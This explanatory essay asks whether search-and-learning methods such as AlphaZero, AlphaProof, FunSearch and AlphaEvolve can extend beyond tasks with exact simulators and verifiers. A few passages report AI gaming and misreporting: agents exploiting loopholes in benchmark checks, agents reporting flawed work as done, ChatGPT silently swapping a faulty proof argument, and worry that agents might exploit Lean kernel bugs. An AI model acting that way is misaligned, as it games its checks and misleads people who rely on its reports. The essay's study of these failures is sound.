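# Do search-and-learning systems need perfect simulators and automatic verifiers?

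## The argument and the conditions it rests on

Search-and-learning systems are AI programs that get better at a task by making many attempts, scoring them, and using the scores to make better attempts. The best-known ones come from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, AlphaProof proves mathematical statements, and in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve a language model writes programs and a computer runs and scores them. All four worked in settings where exact rules or a program could score attempts without human help. Business strategy, litigation and political persuasion have no such automatic scoring, and researchers have argued since at least 2018 over whether the same method can produce agents that are good at them.

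### The loop

A sliding-tile puzzle, with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, can illustrate the method. For this puzzle, a simulator is a program that takes any arrangement of the tiles and any move, and returns the resulting arrangement. Its user can reset it and run it as often as they like. A verifier is a second program that checks whether the tiles are in order at the end of an attempt. If it gave a grade instead, such as the number of tiles in the right place, it would usually be called an evaluator. The reward is the number that training is meant to maximize, here 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next move. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the scramble to the solution or to a cut-off at a hundred moves. A value function is a learned estimate of how well an attempt will turn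 out from a given arrangement.

At first the policy moves tiles almost at random, and a few rollouts from easy scrambles succeed by chance. Training adjusts the network to make the moves in those rollouts more likely. The next batch succeeds more often, and the policy starts to solve harder scrambles. With tree search, the program tries out sequences of moves in the simulator before choosing each move, and uses the value function to judge where they lead. The network is then trained to match the search's choices, so the next search starts from better guesses. In a two-player game, the opponent can be a copy of the same network, which is called self-play.

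A search-and-learning system repeatedly proposes candidates, evaluates them, keeps those that score well, and trains on them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve put their best programs back into the language model's prompt instead of training on them.

Language models are now routinely trained with the same loop. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage in building these models and credited it with strategies that look to humans like reasoning.

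Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that AlphaEvolve needs a check on the very problem it is solving. RLVR needs only a stock of training problems with known answers, and afterwards the model meets new problems with no answer key. Kim treats both as search against a verifier, with AlphaEvolve searching for a solution and RLVR for a policy. But an RLVR-trained model can attempt a task that nobody knows how to score, and whether it does well depends on how far its training carries over.

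### The argument in premises

The case against extending the method is older than today's language-model agents. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) collected several versions of it. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, observed that all the celebrated results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". DeepMind's own researchers granted much of this a year later. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wrote that planning algorithms relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, and that this kept them from direct use in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. Written out in full, the argument needs more steps than its short versions suggest:

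1. The search-and-learning systems that outdid human experts had an exact simulator, an automatic verifier or evaluator, or both.
2. Their skill came from running the loop a very large number of times, and the loop improves a policy only as far as the scores are right.
3. Open-world tasks, such as building a company or winning an election, come with neither a simulator nor a verifier.
4. No stand-in, whether a learned model of the world, an AI judge or a measured real-world outcome, is accurate enough to do the same work.
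5. Skill gained on tasks with exact feedback does not carry over to tasks without it.
6. Therefore search and learning cannot produce agents that are highly capable at open-world tasks.

The first three premises get most of the attention and are fairly easy to defend. Quanta Magazine illustrated the third by comparing a chess program, which needs only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, with a self-driving car, whose objective has to cover prompt delivery, the law and the value of human life. But the conclusion depends most on premises 4 and 5, which are empirical claims that short versions of the argument tend to omit.

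People who make the argument also differ considerably in how much they claim. The modest claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that exact feedback lets a system learn with fewer resources. Refuting it would require showing that training on noisy or late scores generally works as well as training on exact ones with the same resources.

A stronger claim is that these methods produce no superhuman skill at all without exact feedback. One clear counterexample would refute it, and MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, is perhaps a partial one. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while searching with a learned model, without access to the rules during the search. Its training games still followed exact rules and ended in an exact win, draw or loss. Search can therefore work without a perfect simulator, and the claim must be narrowed to say that these methods need exact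 outcomes and unlimited attempts.

The boldest claim is the conclusion, that the method cannot yield capable open-world agents. It does not follow from the claim about superhuman skill. An agent could negotiate well enough to be very useful without surpassing the best human negotiators, and it could have learned to do so from other tasks. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan said that significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks would count against a limit of this kind, as would truly convincing simulations. Cotra proposed another observation, an agent that reliably plans a wedding or does the shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan agreed that this would be "super convincing". They found it harder to say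 what a test would look like for running a company, because success there means having an edge over rivals, who can use the same AI.

### Who holds what

George Gilder's version, one of the most sweeping, is that the map is the territory in chess and Go but not in the real world, as Mind Matters (2021) relays it from the book *Gaming AI*. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), the roboticist Gregory Stein similarly distinguished an agent that plays chess from a robot that must find someone's office in a building it has never seen. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a learned, estimated model differs hugely from a true one when reality is complex. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas generalize readily, since games are "a very, very unusual thing". The journalist Timothy B. Lee bases his argument on robotics and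 the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation is used in the real world. Narayanan's position is milder than any of these. He holds that learning to handle unusual cases will often have to happen inside real organizations doing real tasks, which makes progress slow but not impossible.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel expects models to struggle wherever nobody can build a replayable training target. He and the philosopher Toby Ord both doubt that RLVR will generalize far enough to make up for this. Patel thinks models could get around the problem by learning from their own deployment. Karpathy's view is closer to the modest claim, and Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* similarly summarizes a later Karpathy talk as saying that verifiability shows what will be automated next.

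On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, suggested to Quanta Magazine in 2018 that self-play might help train dialogue systems. Schrittwieser and colleagues proposed learned models as a way to work in domains with no perfect simulator. Cotra worries that AI companies might develop a general, quick-learning system almost entirely through internal use and simulated environments, which would contradict premise 5. According to Patel, the large laboratories are similarly betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving ability.

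### What "verifiable" requires

Much of this dispute is about what makes a task verifiable, which several writers have tried to define. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, Karpathy's test is whether an AI can practise the task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that some automated process can score each one. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, the ability to do it has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation. Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag.

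The AI researcher Jason Wei looks more closely at the check itself. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- speed: checking one solution takes seconds
- scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the score tracks real quality closely
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are

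Wei's "law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's evidence is that nearly every popular benchmark of the past decade had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains almost no cases that could have contradicted the law. More usefully, Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand, such as by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for code. This is harder for other tasks. For example, finding out whether a new diet benefits people takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

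Patel adds that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel, each from an identical starting state. Coding is grindable because engineers can copy a software project into a thousand sealed containers. Patel's counterexample is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet progress had been slower than in coding or mathematics. Patel allows for other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, but emphasizes that Amazon will detect and block a thousand bots rehearsing the same checkout. Companies can build clones of such sites, but this takes considerable labor.

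### Computer use in late 2026

Patel wrote this in June 2026, and added that computer use might soon be solved once AI could build faithful clones by itself. Judging by benchmark scores, computer use now looks roughly solved for short tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop tasks, most of which take a person a couple of minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the best system at 90.2% in August and the best general model without extra aids at 86.0%. In December, Artificial Analysis's *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that three models scored 98% on a set of 52 jobs in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

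Agents do less well on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests them on 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim across a company portal, an inbox and a bank site. In June the best agent completed 20.6% of the workflows in full and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in the autumn, scored 72.6% with partial credit on the subset that runs offline. The rate of full completion has risen more slowly. The highest on Steel's leaderboard is 32.0%, excluding an Anthropic run that reached 41.7% with modified tasks and grading.

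Patel's example has therefore become outdated quickly, though the change was in the direction Patel predicted. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of 31 web services because live sites change their layout, block bots and leave histories that nobody can reproduce. These reasons are very close to Patel's. However, the copies are used for testing, and there is no public information on how much of the laboratories' gains came from training on similar copies, so the support for Patel's explanation is circumstantial.

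The same benchmark also suggests that Patel was too quick to call computer use clearly verifiable. Its designers needed an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and 11.5% of the total score comes from a language model's judgment because no program could do the checking. They also had to look for loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the waypoints, an agent can get credit for a driving route. When Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, split tasks into about 2,800 subgoals to score the steps as well as the end state, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original end-state test. An agent's own report can't replace the check either. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points in Artificial Analysis' test, 349 ended with the agent reporting the work as done and naming no shortfall.

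### Four tasks, nine conditions

Lean is a programming language whose checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. The judgments below compare a Lean proof with a game of Go, an online checkout and an election campaign, first on Karpathy's conditions, then on Wei's, then on Patel's.

| Condition | Go | Lean proof | Online checkout | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | On a clone; a live order is real | No |
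| Efficient | Yes | Yes | On a clone; live shops block bots | No |
| Rewardable | Yes, by the rules | Yes, by the checker | Yes, from the order record | Yes, by the vote count |
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written in Lean | Mostly; the request may be vague | For who won, not for which strategy was good |
| Fast to check | Yes | Usually | Yes | No, months |
| Scalable to check | Yes | Yes | On a clone | No |
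| Low noise | Yes | Yes | Fairly; a check can miss a wrong size | No; much besides the campaign moves votes |
| Continuous reward | No, win or loss | No, accepted or rejected | Partly, by steps completed | Yes, vote share |
| Replayable in parallel | Yes | Yes | On a clone | No |

The election has an official result that nearly everyone accepts, and its vote share is a finer measure than anything Go or Lean provides. But it can't be rerun from the same starting point, so there is no way to tell which of ten thousand decisions mattered. Go provides only one bit of information after a long game, yet it is still the method's most famous success. A program can play millions of games, and averaging many yes-or-no results yields a graded score, as Wei notes. The loop evidently doesn't need a continuous reward if attempts are plentiful.

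A task can be checkable but not replayable, or the reverse. A program can check a purchase on a live site, but the purchase cannot be replayed at scale. A model can write a thousand versions of a persuasive essay from one prompt in minutes, but no program can identify the best one.

A task's place on such a list can also depend on the skill of whoever attempts it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models released over three years. The oldest models' work was too poor for any automatic check to score, so anyone judging by their results would have called the task unverifiable.

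Narayanan also considers the consequences of errors, which none of the lists explicitly includes. Losing a game of Go wastes a little electricity, while a mistaken order loses somebody money, and Narayanan thinks this helps explain why AI research assistants became useful before AI shoppers did. Using a clone of the shop avoids both the financial loss and the bot-blocking. A clone would not help with the essay, because that task lacks a judge. A system learning to be a campaign strategist would need both a stand-in for the voters and a measure of success available before polling day.

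## Exact rules and proof checkers: AlphaZero and AlphaProof

DeepMind built AlphaZero for board games and AlphaProof for proofs in Lean. Both kinds of task meet nearly every condition in the table above. Much of each system is approximate. Their neural networks only estimate how good a position is, and the systems apply exact rules at two points.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as (p, v) = f(s). Given a position s, the policy output p gives a probability for each move, and the value function output v is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

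The search improves on the network's estimates. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one, and for every move in the tree it keeps the four numbers listed in *AlphaViT* (2024): how often the search has tried the move, the total value of the positions it led to, the mean of those values (Q), and the network's probability for the move (P). Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates the new position's value, and the search adds this estimate to the total for every move along the way.

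On the way down, the search always takes the move with the highest score under a fixed rule, which *Chess AI* (2021) gives in full. In words and symbols it is:

score = Q + C × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q favours moves that have gone well so far. The rest of the formula, the exploration term, favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. C sets the balance between the two. C rises as the search goes on, but only by about 0.04 over 800 simulations with the constant used in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020).

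Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network strongly prefers A, but the few simulations that tried B went better. With C set to 1, the figures after sixteen simulations might be:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability P | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Visits so far | 12 | 4 |
| Mean value Q | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Exploration term | 0.80 × 4 / 13 = 0.25 | 0.20 × 4 / 5 = 0.16 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.46 |

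The next simulation therefore tries B. If it reaches a position that the network values at −0.20, B's mean falls to 0.20 and its score to 0.34. A's score is still 0.35, so the following simulation tries A. The search keeps switching between the moves in this way, and over hundreds of simulations most of the visits go to the move with the better results, even if the network initially gave the other a higher probability.

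### Learning from the search

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. If A finished with 300 visits and B with 500, the search's probabilities would be 0.375 and 0.625, compared with the network's 0.80 and 0.20. The program then picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so that its games vary. (In matches it simply takes the most visited move.) It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

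loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result v. If v was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's probabilities p with the search's probabilities π. It is 1.09 in the example and would fall to its minimum of 0.66 if p matched π for both A and B. The last term discourages very large parameters θ. The updated network then plays the next games.

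Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess copy trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer-chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The shogi copy beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

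### The two jobs of the rules

During the search, the rules determine which moves are legal and what position follows each one. Every simulation starts from the current position, so the program has to be able to return there and try something else. If a game averages fifty moves, 44 million games at 800 simulations a move come to about 1.8 trillion simulations. This is feasible in chess because simulating a move takes very little computation and the program can always undo it. A negotiator cannot make the other side forget an offer to see how they would have responded to a different one.

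The exact rules are also used to score finished games, and all of AlphaZero's value estimates ultimately derive from these scores. Random scoring errors could do surprisingly little damage. Suppose the scoring program swapped wins and losses at random in one game out of ten. The average result from any position would shrink to 0.8 of its true figure, but better positions would still have better averages, so AlphaZero could learn the same preferences from more games. If the program instead gave the win to whoever had more pieces left, AlphaZero would become very good at keeping its pieces. Exact rules exclude systematic errors like this. Silver and colleagues did add one convention of their own, counting chess and shogi games as draws if they went on too long.

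MuZero separated the two jobs, using a learned model for the first but still relying on exact results for the second. Even AlphaZero used an inexact value function at every step of its search, and exact results kept correcting that function between games. Silver and colleagues suggest that the search works despite the function's errors because it averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel, whereas the traditional method in chess programs passes the largest error up to the top of the tree.

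### Proof as a one-player game

A Lean user usually builds a proof by applying tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be shown. One tactic, for instance, splits the task of proving "P and Q" into proving P and proving Q. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, turned proving into a game. The state is the list of current assumptions and open goals, an action is a tactic written as text, and Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new state. AlphaProof's software can save any state and restore it later, so the search can try different tactics from the same state, just as a chess program can try different moves from the same position.

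Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof has a higher return. When a proof splits into subgoals, AlphaProof counts only the lowest return among them. If one subgoal takes three tactics and the other seven, the return at the split is −7 rather than the sum, −10. Two subgoals of five tactics each would give −5, although they also take ten tactics in total. The rule therefore rewards the system for dividing a problem evenly. During the search, AlphaProof also prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, which is sensible because the proof is incomplete until every subgoal is proved.

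AlphaProof's selection formula is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, but other parts had to change. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network proposes a sample of tactics and the search samples more in promising parts of the tree. AlphaZero started from random play, whereas AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics and on some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Because AlphaProof has no opponent, it never has to commit to a move and keeps extending one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of its search budget. A separate run of Lean then checks the complete proof and confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

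### Eighty million problems

A Go program can generate an endless supply of new positions by playing itself from the empty board. Mathematics has no such starting point, and people had written far too few problems in Lean to train on. Hubert and colleagues therefore adapted Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions each, which produced about 80 million formal statements. The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for one day), more than the roughly 80,000 used by the main training run.

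For each attempt, the software picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The software prioritised statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave more computation to those AlphaProof repeatedly failed to solve. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data.

The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the final translator got 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors mattered much less than one might expect, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated statement. For example, a translator might state the school identity (a − b) + b = a for Lean's natural numbers. Subtraction there stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the identity fails for a = 0 and b = 1.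 AlphaProof could find this counterexample and learn from a valid disproof of a statement nobody had intended. Adam Marblestone, writing in *Asterisk*, compares such cases to a hallucination that happens to describe something true, but not what the user asked for.

The same disproof would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the original identity holds. A Lean proof or disproof settles only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem its author had in mind. Hubert and colleagues could partly automate the check for such differences by having AlphaProof prove a new translation equivalent to a trusted one, but that requires a trusted translation to begin with. Human formalizers make mistakes too, and the team had to correct benchmark problems whose published Lean versions were false or rested on contradictory assumptions.

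### More computation per problem

After training, AlphaProof can either search for longer or keep learning. To keep learning, it trains on one hard problem and hundreds of thousands of variants written by Gemini, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. The solve rates below are for high-school competition problems (miniF2F), 258 past Olympiad problems without geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

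| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computation per problem grows 360,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the solve rate on Olympiad problems doesn't quite double. Still, the larger search solves problems that the smaller one could not, and because the checker is exact, none of the additional solutions can be a flawed proof that merely looks convincing. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, even though Lean checks combinatorics proofs just as strictly. Part of the reason may be that translation was also weakest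 in combinatorics, but an exact verifier evidently does not guarantee that search and learning will succeed.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues froze AlphaProof before the 2024 Olympiad problems were released. It proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

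This result depended partly on human work. Experts wrote the five statements in Lean by hand, and one of the combinatorics problems took them more than a day. In a side experiment, the team's automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. Human translation may therefore not have been essential to those three solutions, but someone still had to confirm that the automatic translations were correct.

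Lean also doesn't supply the answer to a question such as "find all functions with this property". A proof needs a definite claim, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each problem of this type, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. This removed 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth and hardest. Gemini could be wrong hundreds of times without harm, because a wrong answer would never lead to an accepted proof. A mistake in the translated statement would have been far more serious, since Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

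### Open problems in 2026

All of these competition problems had known solutions. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on the same project. This was an enormous translation of a known proof, but new theorems followed within weeks.

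In October OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics. According to Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with some Lean code, and three of the papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. But Buzzard counted around 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted by theHigherGeometer on Mathstodon, 2026). For one conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

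A written proof and its Lean version can also establish the same theorem by different arguments. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that the arguments differ. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version requires five and reaches its bound by another route. They conclude that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, though they don't dispute the theorem or take a position on whether the written proof is correct. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which relied on the wrong factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this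 argument in Lean, ChatGPT replaced it with a correct one without mentioning the change.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted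 it.

So many checkers were necessary because the kernel is also software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by a Lean developer, describes a spike in newly found kernel bugs that summer, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted, but wrote a checker that was itself formally proved correct and finished it just in time for the Riemann proof.

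OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on December 4. Its counterexample is a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that Lean accepted the theorem about one such space, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) points out that only one of the two routes to the result has a Lean proof. Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind the other route, has invited people to use their own AIs to work on formalizing it.

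### Lean in training and Lean afterwards

The public record only partly supports the view, held by some, that these proofs are AlphaProof's method on a larger scale. Hubert and colleagues describe exactly how Lean's verdicts were used in AlphaProof's training. The published discussion of the 2026 proofs is mostly about checking them afterwards. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement covers the code and the checkers, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects accounts of how Alpöge worked and how others verified the result. Neither discusses how Anthropic trained the model.

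How the models worked provides some indirect evidence. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarizes, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code. Buzzard had the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. For that release, Lean seems to have been mainly a check on proofs that the model could already write in ordinary mathematical prose. The Riemann proof, by contrast, took months of repeated, expert-guided work, and its 17 million lines presumably went through Lean many times as they grew. If so, Lean guided the search for that proof, as AlphaEvolve's scoring programs do, whether or not it was used in training.

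Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The skill at informal proof matters more for the argument about open-world tasks. A model could have acquired it from Lean's feedback, from problems with known answers, or from written proofs graded by another model. Only the last method replaces Lean, the proof checker AlphaProof used, with an imperfect judge.

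## Scoring programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. In many other problems, the goal is to find the best example of something, such as the largest set with a certain property or the fastest piece of code, and a short program can often grade every candidate. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) showed that a language model combined with such a grading program can make new discoveries. Its system, FunSearch, keeps the language model's parameters fixed and improves a stored collection of programs instead.

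### How FunSearch works

The user supplies an "evaluate" function that scores candidates, and usually a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left for the language model to rewrite. In the cap set problem, for example, the candidates are sets of vectors whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3, where 3 counts as 0 and 4 counts as 1. The aim is to find the largest cap set. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

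In two dimensions, a reader can do the evaluator's work by hand. The set {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)} contains four triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0), so the set passes and scores 4. Adding (2,2) makes it fail, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

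The skeleton for this problem starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities. At first this function gives every vector the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, it builds the four-vector set above, which is the largest possible in two dimensions. In eight dimensions the same procedure stops at 256 vectors, and a larger set requires a better ordering of the 6,561 candidates.

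FunSearch looks for one by repeating four steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and samples two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both versions of the priority function into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the empty heading of a third version.
3. The language model writes the third version.
4. An evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score on the same island.

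Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the worse-scoring half of the islands. It restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Splitting the population into islands makes the whole search less likely to get stuck with programs that no small change improves.

FunSearch's language model was Codey, a fairly small Google model for writing code, and the experiments used roughly a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that Codey made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea.

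### Cap sets and bins

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, but this low success rate is acceptable because the successful runs are easy to identify. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector makes the three sum to zero, so a program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third vector is never in the set.

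People helped FunSearch improve a related result, the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. FunSearch first raised this bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

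FunSearch also improved on standard rules for bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must fit into as few bins as possible. "First fit" uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit" uses the fullest bin with enough room. The figures below show how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. OR1 is a benchmark set with few items, OR4 is one with many, and the Weibull sets imitate real scheduling problems.

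| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the OR benchmarks, FunSearch evolved its rule only on problems the size of OR1, yet its advantage grew on larger ones. The new rule puts an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise puts it where more space will remain, which avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. The evaluator counts bins exactly, but the items are simulated, so the rule's savings in a real warehouse would depend on how closely the real items resemble the simulated ones.

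### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept this basic loop and relaxed most of its restrictions:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel on AI chips |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
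| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores and outputs, and background material |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models, which need far fewer attempts, so it can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. To save time, it can run harder tests only on candidates that pass easier ones. Users can also have it optimize several scores at once, which often improves results even on the one score they care about, possibly because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

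A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve can add these grades to the other scores or use them to reject candidates. The search then depends partly on an imperfect evaluator, though Novikov and colleagues had not optimized the system for this use.

On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The evaluator rounded every entry to a whole or half number before checking the solution, so that no approximate solution passed as an exact one.

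For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a construction rather than output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One compute-heavy call to a language model can then lead to millions of checks that each take little compute.

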